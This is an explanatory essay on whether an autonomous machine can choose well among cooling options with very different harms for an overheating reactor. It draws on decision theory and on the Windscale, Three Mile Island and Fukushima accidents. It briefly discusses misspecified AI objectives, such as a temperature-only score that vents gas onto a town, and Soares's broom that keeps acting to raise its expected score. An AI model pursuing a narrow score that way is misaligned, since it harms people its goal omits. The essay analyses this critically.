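# Whether a machine can choose correctly in the real world without human input when its options carry very different harms

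## The overheating reactor and the argument drawn from it

An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. It can often reach the goal people gave it in several ways. These can differ greatly in the harm they do, and a short statement of the goal rarely mentions the differences. Artificial intelligence, decision theory, safety engineering and the philosophy of mind all bear on whether a machine can still choose correctly with nobody to consult. An overheating reactor is a good test case because several of the available actions would cool it, but some of those would also kill people.

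### The reactor case

In a chemical plant, a reaction inside a steel vessel gives off heat, and the cooling system that removes the heat fails. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), thermal runaway begins when the reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings absorb it. The European Commission Joint Research Centre explains that the vessel does not stabilise by itself because heat removal grows linearly with temperature while heat production grows exponentially, so the contents heat faster as they get hotter. Pressure causes most of the damage, since it can burst the vessel.

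A machine that runs the plant has been instructed to cool the reactor. It has five options, where an option is any course of action open to it at the moment of choice, including waiting.

The machine can flood the vessel with water. Water is cold and plentiful, but some chemicals react violently with it, and the contents may explode. In September 2024, water from a corroded sprinkler reached reactive pool-treatment chemicals at a warehouse in Conyers, Georgia, and set off fires and a huge plume of toxic smoke, according to the CSB (2026), the US federal board that investigates chemical accidents. Responders put out an early fire there with as little water as they could, to avoid making the reaction worse (AIHA, 2025).

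The machine can open a vent to relieve the pressure, but the wind then carries the vapour. Etchells, in *The Protection of Reactors Containing Exothermic Reactions*, notes that some companies fit no emergency vent because their materials are too hazardous to release and they cannot design a reliable way to treat or contain them. In April 2004 a reactor in Dalton, Georgia, overheated and released a cloud of allyl alcohol that sent 154 people to hospital and forced more than 200 families to leave their homes, according to the CSB's *MFG Chemical Inc. Toxic Gas Release* (2006).

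It can inject an inhibitor, a chemical that stops the reaction. This does little harm, provided that an inhibitor exists for this reaction, that the plant has some in stock and that it mixes through the whole vessel.

The machine can empty the vessel into a quench tank, where cold liquid cools and dilutes the contents. According to HSE's *Quench Systems*, the liquid must be compatible with the reactants and mix with them fast enough, and the tank must have room for both, allowing for foaming and swelling. HSE considers quenching a questionable defence if a failed stirrer can start the runaway, because quenching depends on good mixing.

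The machine can instead call a person and wait. At T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007, one of the owners went to the control room to help with a reactor that had probably lost its cooling. The reactor burst a few minutes later, killing him and three other people, according to AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute. The trade magazine EHS Today reported that the explosion came about ten minutes after the first sign of trouble was reported.

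A nuclear reactor poses the same kind of problem with different substances. After the chain reaction stops, the fission products keep decaying and producing heat. Steam reacts with very hot fuel cladding to produce hydrogen, which can explode. Venting protects the containment building but exposes people living downwind to radioactive gas.

### The argument

From this case one can build an argument about what a machine acting alone would need.

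1. There are many ways to reach a real goal.
2. Some of those ways do grave harm.
3. The goal does not mark out which ones.
4. No list made in advance covers them all.
5. So choosing well takes wide factual knowledge, a grasp of which harms matter, and the judgement to weigh them.
6. A machine can have these things. (In the rival version, it cannot.)

People who agree on everything up to premise 5 can therefore draw opposite conclusions. If a machine can have the knowledge and judgement, the argument describes what engineers have to build, and if it cannot, the argument is a reason to keep a person at the controls.

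The five options already illustrate the first two premises. Premise 3, the trouble with the bare goal, is an instance of a general problem that the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described in *Of myths and moonshine*. Soares (2017) quotes the passage at length in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. The objective does not penalise changes to the other *n* − *k* variables, so the system changes them whenever doing so improves its score even slightly, often to an extreme. If the score in the reactor case is the temperature alone, *k* is 1, and the concentration of gas in the town is one of the remaining variables. If venting would bring the vessel down to 60 °C and the inhibitor only to 80 °C (both figures are invented), a machine that scores options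 by temperature will vent.

Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a second difficulty. In his example, the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* has to fill a cauldron. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can raise its expected score a little by fetching more water. Likewise, a machine that has already injected the inhibitor has some reason to flood the vessel as well, because its thermometer might be faulty.

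An obvious remedy is to add conditions to the goal, such as cooling the reactor without releasing gas or bursting anything. Each condition adds a variable to the score. Premise 4 concerns whether the list of conditions ever ends, and the evidence on this is more mixed than the premise implies.

In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg argued against having a system look up its situation in a table of prepared responses, because the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a plant (stirrer running, vent blocked, wind towards the town) make 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, a little over a million, and thirty make more than a billion. This is a strong objection to a literal table but a weaker one to rules, because a rule such as "above 200 degrees, empty the vessel" covers many rows at once. Plants do run on rules of this kind. Margetts (1987)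 examined a batch reactor with an automatic trip. A programmable controller lets the contents out through a valve in the base into a tank of cold water, and a bursting disc serves as a backup if the trip fails. The machine acts in an emergency without anyone's approval, and it needs no judgement because its designers weighed the options beforehand.

Such a trip depends on its designers knowing what can go wrong. AIHA (2026) reports that the caramel-colouring process at one Givaudan plant needed a pressure relief system about four times larger than the one in use, and the CSB's chairperson said the company had not recognised that a runaway reaction could happen. The accident killed workers in the control room. T2 had also missed the hazard in its process, despite several near-misses. These accidents show that real hazard lists can be incomplete, but not that every list must be. CSB investigators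 worked out the likely course of the T2 accident by testing the company's recipe, and the company could presumably have run similar tests before the explosion.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic. He writes that unless people carefully limit how they deploy an AI system, rare special cases keep turning up, and finding and fixing them all takes decades. He calls the fixes "AI-complete", a term for problems that seem to need general intelligence. If he is right, finishing the list of special cases would require the general intelligence that the list was meant to replace.

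Premise 5 also follows from the earlier premises only for emergencies in which no reliable and harmless option is left, for example because the stirrer has stopped, the inhibitor has run out and the quench tank is full. The machine then has to know something about the chemistry, the pipework, the weather and the town, and compare a probable release of gas with a less probable explosion. If a plant has one option that works in nearly every accident and hurts nobody, a machine can take it each time without weighing the alternatives.

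Kingston (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* that machines fail at this kind of choice because they lack general knowledge. A human driver slows down near a school at the end of the day, knowing that children may dash out from behind parked cars. He wrote that an automated car would not do so unless someone had programmed a rule for it. Kingston counted any system that recognises a situation and applies an "if this, then do that" rule as artificial intelligence, and his criticism of such systems is fair. It applies less well to language models, since their training text contains many facts about children and schools.

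### Four separate questions

Cases like this one raise four questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

The machine's choice depends partly on what information it has about the consequences of its options. If it has no information about how the contents react with water, it may flood the vessel, however carefully its builders taught it to protect human life.

A machine can predict the consequences of its choice and still give them the wrong weight. It might predict the path of the gas street by street and still open the vent, because its score measures only the temperature. Soares describes goals and capabilities as orthogonal, meaning that how well a system optimises doesn't determine what it optimises. More knowledge of chemistry would therefore not help the machine that vents, nor would better values help the one that floods.

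Whether a machine could have this ability is a question about every machine that could ever be built, so the failures of present machines do little to settle it. One working example would show that it is possible, but showing that it is impossible would take more than a record of accidents, perhaps a mathematical limit or an argument about what judgement is.

Whether people should use the machine without a person depends on more than how well it chooses. A plant might reasonably install a mediocre machine because a runaway reaction leaves ten minutes to act and the only chemist is asleep. A government might forbid an excellent one because it wants a person to be accountable for any gas released. Brooks has observed that most successful AI deployments have a human somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence "smooths the edges". His observation is relevant to what to deploy now, but it is weak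 evidence on whether a machine could ever do without the human.

### What "without human input" means

Human input here means information, instruction or approval that a person gives after the emergency has begun. An operator who radios that the stirrer has stopped is giving human input, even though she has ordered nothing. A machine also has human input if a supervisor approves each step, even if nobody touches the controls. A safety limit that a chemist programmed last year doesn't count, and neither does anything in a model's training data, because if earlier contributions counted, no machine could be said to work without human input.

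Kingston, writing about legal causation, separates systems that recommend an action from systems that take one. A machine that only advises opening the vent leaves the choice with the operator. A machine that announces its choice and acts thirty seconds later unless somebody objects falls between the two, and is under human oversight only if someone is watching. Calling for help is itself one of the machine's options, and only the answer counts as human input, so the machine has to judge alone whether an answer is worth waiting minutes for.

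### The start-button objection

Someone may object that no machine decision is free of human input, since people start every machine and set its goal. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, develops a version of this objection using a fully automated car factory, where a person presses a button and robots build a car. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a substitute instead of halting, so the finished car differs from the blueprint. Calderonio argues that the robots did not decide to adapt, because their program provided for adaptation from the beginning and nothing would have happened without the button.

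One objection to Calderonio's position is that his factory is merely automated. He answers with a distinction from Johnson and Verdicchio, who call a system automated if its whole course of execution is fixed in advance and autonomous if that course is determined in real time by the input the system receives. He grants that the factory is autonomous by this test but points out that it still needs the button. Another objection is that people respond to triggers too. Calderonio answers that a sleeper woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed, while the factory has to start when the button is pressed. For the same reason, he resists describing the button press as delegation, since delegation normally involves some acceptance by whoever receives the task and a program can only be activated.

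Soares, who approaches the question from AI safety, would agree with much of this. He writes that a system's actions only ever follow from instructions that people initiate. But even if all of this is true, it does not change the reactor case. Whoever started the plant's machine in March did not know that the cooling would fail in June with the wind blowing towards the town. That person's button press contains no information about whether to vent or to inject, and neither does the goal, as premise 3 asserts. The machine's processing of its sensor readings in June selects the option. Calderonio himself describes the factory's improvised car as unforeseeable and uncontrollable for the person who pressed the button.

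Calderonio's argument is stronger on responsibility. He holds that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can still be blamed if it kills the wrong person, because the commander could have left it off and could foresee that it might err. The same reasoning would apply to managers who put a machine in charge of a reactor. It is relevant to whether they should use the machine without a person, but it doesn't settle how well the machine chooses.

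Russell similarly set aside the machine's inner life, writing in 2014 that the primary concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high ...". Two years later, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he called the Hollywood theory of spontaneously evil machines silly and said the real problem was machines that become very good at achieving something other than what people want. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes a later version of the argument, in which a highly competent machine and people who cannot specify their preferences completely are enough to cause catastrophe.

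This is a reason to examine the machine's decisions, but it does not prove that good judgement is possible without a mind. Russell also uses "quality" to mean the expected utility of an action under a function that the human designer has presumably specified. If that function depends only on temperature, a machine that cools the reactor by gassing the town has made a high-quality decision, so a *correct* decision has to meet some further standard.

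## What makes a decision correct when the harms differ

Suppose the machine injects the inhibitor and the vessel cools with little damage. A chemist later finds that the contents would not have reacted with water, so flooding the vessel would have done even less harm. The machine's choice was wrong in the sense that a better option was available, but good in the sense that the information it had at the time did not rule out an explosion from flooding.

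A choice is correct in outcome if it turns out to be the best option, and correct in prospect if it is the best option given the evidence available at the time.

### The doctor and the three drugs

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through it. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

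Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best drug. A is therefore the correct choice judged by what she knows beforehand, but it is also the only option certain to be incorrect judged by its outcome. Most people would also blame her for prescribing B, even if John recovered.

The case shows that the option most likely to turn out best can be the wrong choice. B has an even chance of being the best drug and A has none, but choosing on that basis ignores how much worse B might be. The encyclopedia assigns a value of +100 to a complete cure, +90 to a partial cure and −100 to death. The expected value is then 90 for A and 0 each for B and C. On these values, Jill should prescribe B only if she is more than 95% sure that it is the cure.

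Jill's beliefs can also differ from what her evidence supports. If she misread the literature and felt certain about B, prescribing it would make sense given her beliefs but would still be the wrong choice on the evidence. Similarly, if a machine's sensors show that the stirrer has stopped but its estimates are still based on good mixing, its choice may fit those estimates perfectly and still be incorrect in prospect.

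### The reactor case in numbers

The figures in the table below are invented. A harm of 1 is something like a ruined batch, and a harm of 1000 is an explosion that kills many people. The table leaves out the option of calling a person, because the harm of waiting depends on how long the person takes to answer.

| Option | Possible harms | Likeliest harm | Worst harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
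| Flood with water | 95%: 1; 5%: 1000 (explosion) | 1 | 1000 | 50.95 |
| Open the vent | certain: 30 (poisoning) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Inject the inhibitor | 97%: 2; 3%: 500 (runaway) | 2 | 500 | 16.94 |
| Empty into the quench tank | 90%: 5; 10%: 500 (runaway) | 5 | 500 | 54.5 |

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. For water, this is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1000 = 50.95.

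Three machines with the same information take different actions because they compare harms differently. One that compares only the most likely outcomes floods the vessel, one that chooses the option with the least bad worst case opens the vent, and one that minimises expected harm injects the inhibitor.

The inhibitor is also very unlikely to be correct in outcome. It turns out best only if water would have exploded and the inhibitor works. If these are independent, the probability of both is 0.05 × 0.97, a little under 5%. So when a machine minimises expected harm, an investigator will usually be able to point to something better it could have done.

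### Which rule to use

The likeliest-outcome rule is the easiest to reject. A machine that follows it floods the vessel even if the explosion would be a million times worse, because the rule ignores the 5% chance of an explosion. The rule works well enough when the unlikely outcomes are about as bad as the likely ones. But in the reactor case, the unlikely explosion accounts for 50 of the 50.95 units of expected harm from water.

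A machine that avoids the worst case poisons people every time to escape a 3% chance of something worse. It would do so even if the inhibitor failed only once in a million emergencies, which would bring the inhibitor's expected harm down to about 2. This is hard to defend if the probabilities are reliable.

The probability estimates may not be good, and then caution looks more reasonable. Suppose the evidence shows only that the inhibitor fails between 1% and 10% of the time. Its expected harm is then between 6.98 and 51.8, and it beats venting only if the failure rate is below about 5.6%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. Some say there is no determinate answer, and others say either option is permissible. Still others count unclear probabilities against an option, which would presumably favour venting.

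If the probabilities are reliable, minimising expected harm should also minimise total harm over many emergencies. Over a hundred emergencies like this one, injecting would do about 1,694 units of harm, venting 3,000, flooding 5,095 and quenching 5,450. This argument is weaker for an operator whose plant has only one emergency, but it applies to a manufacturer that can put the same program in hundreds of plants.

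The case for using expected value doesn't have to depend on repetition. Decision theorists have proved that if choices meet certain conditions of consistency, numbers can be assigned to the outcomes so that the permissible options are exactly those with the best expected value. One of these conditions is the sure-thing principle. If the machine ought to inject when the wind blows towards the town, and ought to inject when it doesn't, and cannot affect the wind, then it ought to inject without checking the wind. The theorem doesn't fix the numbers, so someone who thinks an explosion is worse than its death toll alone would make it can enter 3000 instead of 1000.

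The best-known complaint about the rule is that nobody can follow it. Feldman (2006) applied it to Jill in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*. He found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, so a real doctor in Jill's position would have well over a million alternatives, counting doses and combinations. Each alternative has thousands of possible outcomes, and Feldman thought the patient would die before the doctor could assign a value and a probability to every one.

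A machine controlling a reactor has fewer options to compare than a doctor choosing a drug, and it does arithmetic faster, although computing the best choice can still be infeasible. But Feldman's deeper point is that the calculation needs values and probabilities, which faster arithmetic doesn't supply.

Perhaps a machine can choose correctly without precise numbers. In *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (2013), based on a 1991 lecture, Fox and Krause argued that it is often hard to put objective numbers on death, pain or distress. They preferred a machine that collects arguments for and against each option. In one comparison they describe, researchers built two diagnostic systems from the records of some 400 patients, each with one of five stomach and bowel conditions. One system calculated probabilities, and the other used non-numerical rules about how symptoms and diseases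 go together, for example that an elderly patient who has lost weight may have cancer. Both were right about 70% of the time, but the rule-based system needed only half of the symptom data.

This is encouraging for ordinary diagnosis but less so for reactors, because diagnostic accuracy counts every mistake equally, and the mistakes in the reactor case differ in harm by a factor of hundreds. Fox and Krause also cite a study in which a system without numbers differed from a probabilistic one only on diagnoses with a prior probability of 3% or less, which is about as rare as the events that matter in the reactor case.

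### What one fact is worth

Suppose flooding can cause an explosion only if the contents react with water, and the machine can find out whether they do. There is a 95% chance that they don't react, in which case it floods the vessel, with a harm of 1. If they do react, it injects the inhibitor, with an expected harm of 16.94. Before the machine finds out, the expected harm is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 16.94, or about 1.8.

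Learning the fact therefore lowers expected harm by about 15.1, from 16.94 to 1.8. The machine should look for it if the harm added by the search, for example through the extra minutes of heating, is less than that. Learning for certain whether the inhibitor will work would lower expected harm by nearly as much, about 14.1, since the machine could inject it if it will work and vent otherwise.

A less reliable test is worth less. If it misses one dangerous reaction in five but never gives a false alarm, expected harm falls only to about 11.6. Information has value only when it might change the choice. If the test misses more than about 31% of dangerous reactions, the machine should inject whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing.

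Judging whether a machine was correct in prospect includes judging its decision whether to check before acting. A machine that never checks anything may well make the best choice on the little evidence it has. But checking was also an option, so if the machine could have read the safety data sheet in a second and didn't, it made its mistake then. Fox and Krause similarly held that a decision theory for autonomous systems has to cover machines that formulate questions as well as take decisions.

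### The weight of poisoning

The figure of 30 for venting combines a prediction of how many people will fall ill with a judgement of how much each illness matters. Someone might accept the prediction but count each illness half as heavily, which would reduce the figure to 15 and give venting the lowest expected harm. The choice changes from the inhibitor to venting when venting's figure falls below 16.94, the expected harm of the inhibitor.

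Two machines could therefore use the same chemistry, wind data and probabilities, yet take different actions because they assign different weights to poisoning. Each would be minimising expected harm by its own weights. No further fact about the plant would show which was right, so whether a choice is correct when it is made depends partly on a moral judgement.

Engineers often set such weights without claiming to have made a moral judgement. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes self-driving cars whose planning software scores each candidate path with a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and Wang writes that no one claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear the risk.

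### Harms that resist a common scale

All of this assumes that a single scale can measure both poisoning and explosions. Some philosophers deny that such a scale always exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better career, and it doesn't seem to.

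The same test applies to the reactor. Suppose venting would damage the lungs of forty residents, another option would kill one worker, and neither seems worse. If the two were equally bad, venting would become the better option if it harmed only thirty-nine residents. Anyone who still can't rank them after that change does not regard the original options as equally bad.

There are several explanations for why neither of two options may seem better. One is that a ranking exists but people don't know enough to find it. John Broome's explanation is that "at least as good as" is vague and has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are so different that neither seems more creative, but Mozart is clearly more creative than some very bad sculptor. A series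 of slightly more creative sculptors connects the bad one to Michelangelo, and she thinks no such small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Critics dispute this argument.

The disagreement affects what a machine may do when it cannot rank its options. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that it may toss a coin if the obstacle is uncertainty, vagueness or a complete lack of comparability, but that if the options are on a par, how they compare never makes a coin toss permissible. She wants machines to recognise these choices and bring in a person. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* reports that she leads a project on designing systems around this idea, with a UK research grant for AI safety. In an emergency, there may be nobody to answer. But Chang distinguishes reasons based on how the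 options compare from outside reasons, such as saving time, and a machine with four minutes left presumably has a good outside reason to pick one.

Wang doubts that present machines designed as optimisers can recognise a hard choice at all, though he treats large language models separately. A weighted sum always ranks two options or scores them as equal, so it cannot represent options that are neither ranked nor equal. The main alternative is Pareto optimisation, which discards any option that another beats in one respect without losing in any other, and leaves the rest unranked. This doesn't identify hard choices either. Wang points out that it would leave preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake unranked, because the cake is better in one respect, although the choice between them is easy.

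In the reactor case, the Pareto method still narrows the four options to two if explosions and runaways count as one kind of harm, poisoning counts as another, and minor damage is ignored. The expected blast harm is 50 for water, 50 for the quench tank, 15 for the inhibitor and 0 for the vent, and only the vent poisons anyone. The inhibitor is therefore better than water or the quench tank, and no exchange rate between blast and poison is needed to show this. That leaves the inhibitor and the vent, and if they are incommensurable, choosing either one is not a mistake.

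A plant's owners can also decide between blast and poison before any emergency. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, discarded those that were worse than another on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, a computer can rank the patients for each new liver by itself. The owners could likewise decide at the design stage how to weigh blast against poison. The machine would still act without human input, but it would be carrying out someone else's resolution of the hard choice. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot resolve a hard choice for themselves by deliberating, rather than by picking arbitrarily.

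### Harms that take absolute priority

Some people would refuse to weigh certain harms against others. James Griffin called it "trumping" when any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If avoiding explosions trumps avoiding poisoning, the machine vents, because venting is the only option with no chance of an explosion. If avoiding poisoning comes first, the machine rules out venting and injects.

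Always ranking one harm above the other makes the choice easy, but it leads to extreme decisions. A machine that put preventing explosions first would gas a whole city to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a blast. Banning any risk of killing someone is no better, because it could leave the machine with no permissible option.

One might instead forbid an action only if its chance of killing someone exceeds a limit, say 4%. This excludes water and the quench tank and allows the inhibitor. Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with such limits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a marksman and two skiers. The same problem arises at the plant if two reactors overheat together. Injecting the inhibitor into either one carries a 3% risk, which is allowed, but if both are injected, the chance that at least one runs away is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, which is over the limit.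 The machine may therefore press two buttons one after the other but may not press a single button that does both, which makes no sense.

A very large but finite penalty works better. In one version, the value of saving lives approaches a limit of 100 as more people are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1000. An agent with these values would never take an action certain to kill an innocent person in order to save others, but it would accept up to a 10% risk of doing so if enough lives were at stake. The drawback is that once the value is close to its limit, saving another thousand people adds almost nothing to it.

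### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Expected harm becomes an unreliable guide when the probabilities are tiny and the harms have no upper limit. Suppose someone suggests a one-in-a-billion chance that injecting the inhibitor starts a chain of events with a harm of a trillion. This adds 1000 to the inhibitor's expected harm and makes it by far the worst option. Nobody could say whether the true chance was one in a billion or one in a trillion, yet the decision would depend on which it was.

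In philosophy, *fanaticism* is the view that a big enough harm can always outweigh a smaller certain one, however improbable the larger harm is. Ignoring very small probabilities is a natural way to avoid fanaticism, but the decision then depends on how the possibilities are divided up. If the machine ignores anything below 1%, and its designers list the 3% runaway as four separate failures of 0.75% each, it ignores the entire risk. Small chances also add up. If a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster is ignored at each of ten thousand plants, the chance that at least one of them suffers it is about 63%.

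The other standard remedy is to put an upper limit on how much any harm can count. But near the limit, an explosion that kills ten thousand people counts as barely worse than one that kills a thousand, and it is hard to see why the additional victims should matter less.

Even fanaticism has a respectable argument in its favor. Suppose a town has a million people. One policy is certain to help one resident, chosen at random. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of helping every resident, each by slightly more. Every resident has the same chance of being helped under both policies and would gain more under the second, so the second is better for each of them, although it will almost certainly help nobody. But fanatical agents sometimes make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off than another series they could have made, and they will even give something up to avoid information.

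No agreed solution exists for people or machines, but designers can often work around the problem. For example, the dangers in an overheating reactor may have chances of a few in a hundred, as in the invented figures, and the ordinary calculation is good enough for chances of that size.

### What standard is fair to a machine

A correct decision need not produce the best outcome. Jill prescribes the right drug but would fail a test that required the best outcome every time, and a machine could pass that test reliably only by knowing the future. An argument that machines cannot pass it would apply equally to people. The test also rewards luck, since it would judge a machine that always floods the vessel correct in nineteen emergencies out of twenty.

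A correct decision is better defined as the best choice on the evidence, but this definition is hard to apply to a single case. Feldman imagines a drunken doctor who keeps getting his sums wrong, gives up and hands over the first bottle in the drawer, which happens to hold the drug with the highest expected value. He also imagines a careful doctor whose calculator malfunctions because of solar radiation, leading him to choose a drug with a lower expected value that happens to cure the patient completely. Feldman uses these cases to show that the expected value of a choice does not determine whether the person who made it is to blame. They also show why one good choice is weak evidence that a machine decides well. A tester would have to run the machine through many emergencies and change one fact at a time, for example by making a container's contents react with water, to see whether its choice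 changes when it should.

A third standard is what a competent person would do in the same position. Such a person might follow Feldman's advice for people who don't know what to do, which is to ask an expert if one is at hand, follow conventional morality, toss a coin over small matters, and calculate only when the options are few and the figures are available. This standard is lower, but it is the relevant one when a machine would replace a person. Suppose, again with invented figures, that trained operators inject the inhibitor half the time and open the vent the other half, for an average expected harm of 23.5. A machine that injects nine times in ten and makes the serious mistake of flooding once in ten averages 20.3, which is still less harm than the operators do.

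That machine isn't choosing correctly, since always injecting would lower the figure to 16.94, and its designers would have good reason to keep working on it. But it would be strange to say it lacks the judgement the job requires while trusting the operators to do the job. How demanding this standard is depends on how well real operators choose when the vessel is hot and they have a few minutes to act.

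## What people and automatic systems have done in overheating reactors

In several nuclear accidents, operators have had to choose between dangerous ways of cooling a reactor, and official inquiries later asked them what they had known and feared. The people in charge at Windscale, Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi were trained and experienced, but they chose well at some moments and badly at others. At Three Mile Island, they overrode an automatic system that was responding correctly.

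### Windscale, 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, had two reactors that made plutonium for British bombs. In each, fans blew air through a large block of graphite that held the uranium fuel, and the warm air left through a chimney. In October 1957 the core of one reactor caught fire. A committee under Sir William Penney interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits for its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

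The operators normally cooled this reactor by blowing more air through it. They did so when they saw the temperature climbing, and the air fed the fire. They next tried liquid carbon dioxide from the neighbouring Calder Hall reactor. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, but hot enough metal can strip the oxygen out of it, and the fire kept burning.

The only remaining option was water. Lowry (2017), in a blog post that draws on the inquiry's transcript, explains that molten metal takes the oxygen from water and leaves hydrogen, which could have mixed with the incoming air and exploded. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, put on breathing apparatus and climbed 80 feet to the top of the reactor building to look at the fire. He told the inquiry that they were "quite honestly frightened of the water" because they didn't know whether it would cause an explosion.

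They used water anyway, as a last resort, on the Friday morning. Tuohy also had the fans turned off, and the fire went out without an explosion. By then the chimney had released radioactive iodine, which settled on pasture and passed into cows' milk. The authorities banned milk from farms across about 500 square kilometres.

Tuohy and his colleagues tried their options roughly in order from least to most frightening. That is reasonable when nobody can estimate the chance of an explosion, but the fire burned all night while they tried the gentler methods. They needed to know how the burning core would react with water, and Tuohy's testimony suggests that nobody on the site knew. A machine with wide general knowledge might not have known either, and one with only the rule "more air means more cooling" would have increased the airflow, as the operators first did.

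### Three Mile Island, 1979

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators wrongly turned the cooling down. At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds and the reactor within eight. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A control room light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

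Cooling water poured out through the valve, and the pressure fell. Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which injected about 3,800 litres of water a minute.

The operators could leave the pumps running or cut them back, and they feared overfilling the system. Their training had taught them never to let it "go solid", or fill completely with water, because that would make the pressure hard to control and might damage the plant. A gauge showed the water rising in the pressuriser, a tank that normally has a cushion of steam at the top. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and reduced the other to less than a tenth of the original total flow.

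The gauge was correct, but the operators drew the wrong conclusion from it. Water in the reactor was boiling, and the steam bubbles pushed the remaining water up into the pressuriser, so the level there rose while the system as a whole lost water. To recognise this, an operator had to compare the rising level with the falling pressure and the steady temperature. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Frederick's colleague Craig Faust later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The drain pipe below the stuck valve reached about 140°C, and a written procedure gave 93°C as the sign of an open valve. But that pipe often ran hot because of a small leak, so the shift supervisor attributed the reading to leftover heat.

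The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. The top of the core came out of the water and overheated. This produced hydrogen, some of which exploded inside the containment building that afternoon. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection.

A rule with a single input, to inject water when the pressure drops, would therefore have done better than four trained people. Their general knowledge of the plant made them do worse, because it gave them a plausible reason to interfere.

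Less than 40 minutes into the accident, however, Frederick made a better decision. The leaked water was collecting in a pit at the bottom of the containment building, and two pumps were keeping the pit from overflowing by sending the water to a tank in the building next door. Frederick recommended switching the pumps off because he didn't know where the water came from and didn't want to pump water that might be radioactive out of containment. Up to 30,000 litres of slightly radioactive water may already have been pumped out. Frederick noticed that the pumps could contaminate another building as a side effect, though no rule told him to look for that.

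### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

When an earthquake struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, its protection systems automatically shut down the three running reactors, and emergency generators started. The staff expected to cool the reactors by following written procedures. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami more than 15 metres high flooded the generators and switchboards. Unit 1 also lost the battery power for its instruments and controls.

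*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of a government investigation committee's interim report, reconstructs the decisions that followed. TEPCO, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, ran the plant. Unit 1 had a condenser that cooled the reactor by turning its steam back into water, but the condenser's valves closed at about the time the power failed. Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, believed for hours that the condenser was working and that Unit 2 was in greater danger.

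The evidence against this belief came in slowly. Staff revived a water gauge with batteries, some taken from buses, and at about ten in the evening it showed water half a metre above the fuel. The committee thought heat and pressure had probably made the gauge unreliable. By then, radiation in the reactor building had risen so high that Yoshida had banned anyone from entering. The committee observed that he thought at once of his workers' safety but did not ask what the radiation implied about the reactor. Shortly before midnight, a pressure reading of about six atmospheres inside the containment, above its limit of just over five, finally convinced him. Sixteen minutes later he ordered preparations to vent.

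Venting would release radioactive gas over the surrounding towns, but if the staff didn't vent, the containment might burst and release far more. Nobody found this choice very hard once they understood the state of the reactor. The committee concluded that misunderstanding, rather than hesitation, had delayed the venting.

Carrying out the venting was much harder. The emergency procedures assumed that staff could work the valves from the control room, which no longer had power. Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired the investigation, told PBS that TEPCO's manual had not anticipated a total loss of power. The plant also agreed with the prefectural government to wait until residents had left. At 09:02 the emergency centre ordered the venting to begin, wrongly believing that the town of Okuma had finished evacuating. Two workers opened one valve by torchlight. A second pair turned back when they realised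 they might exceed their radiation limit. In the afternoon, staff used a portable compressor from a contractor's office to open a larger valve, and the pressure fell. About an hour later, at 15:36, an explosion that the committee attributed to hydrogen blew apart the reactor building. Explosions followed at Units 3 and 4 over the next few days.

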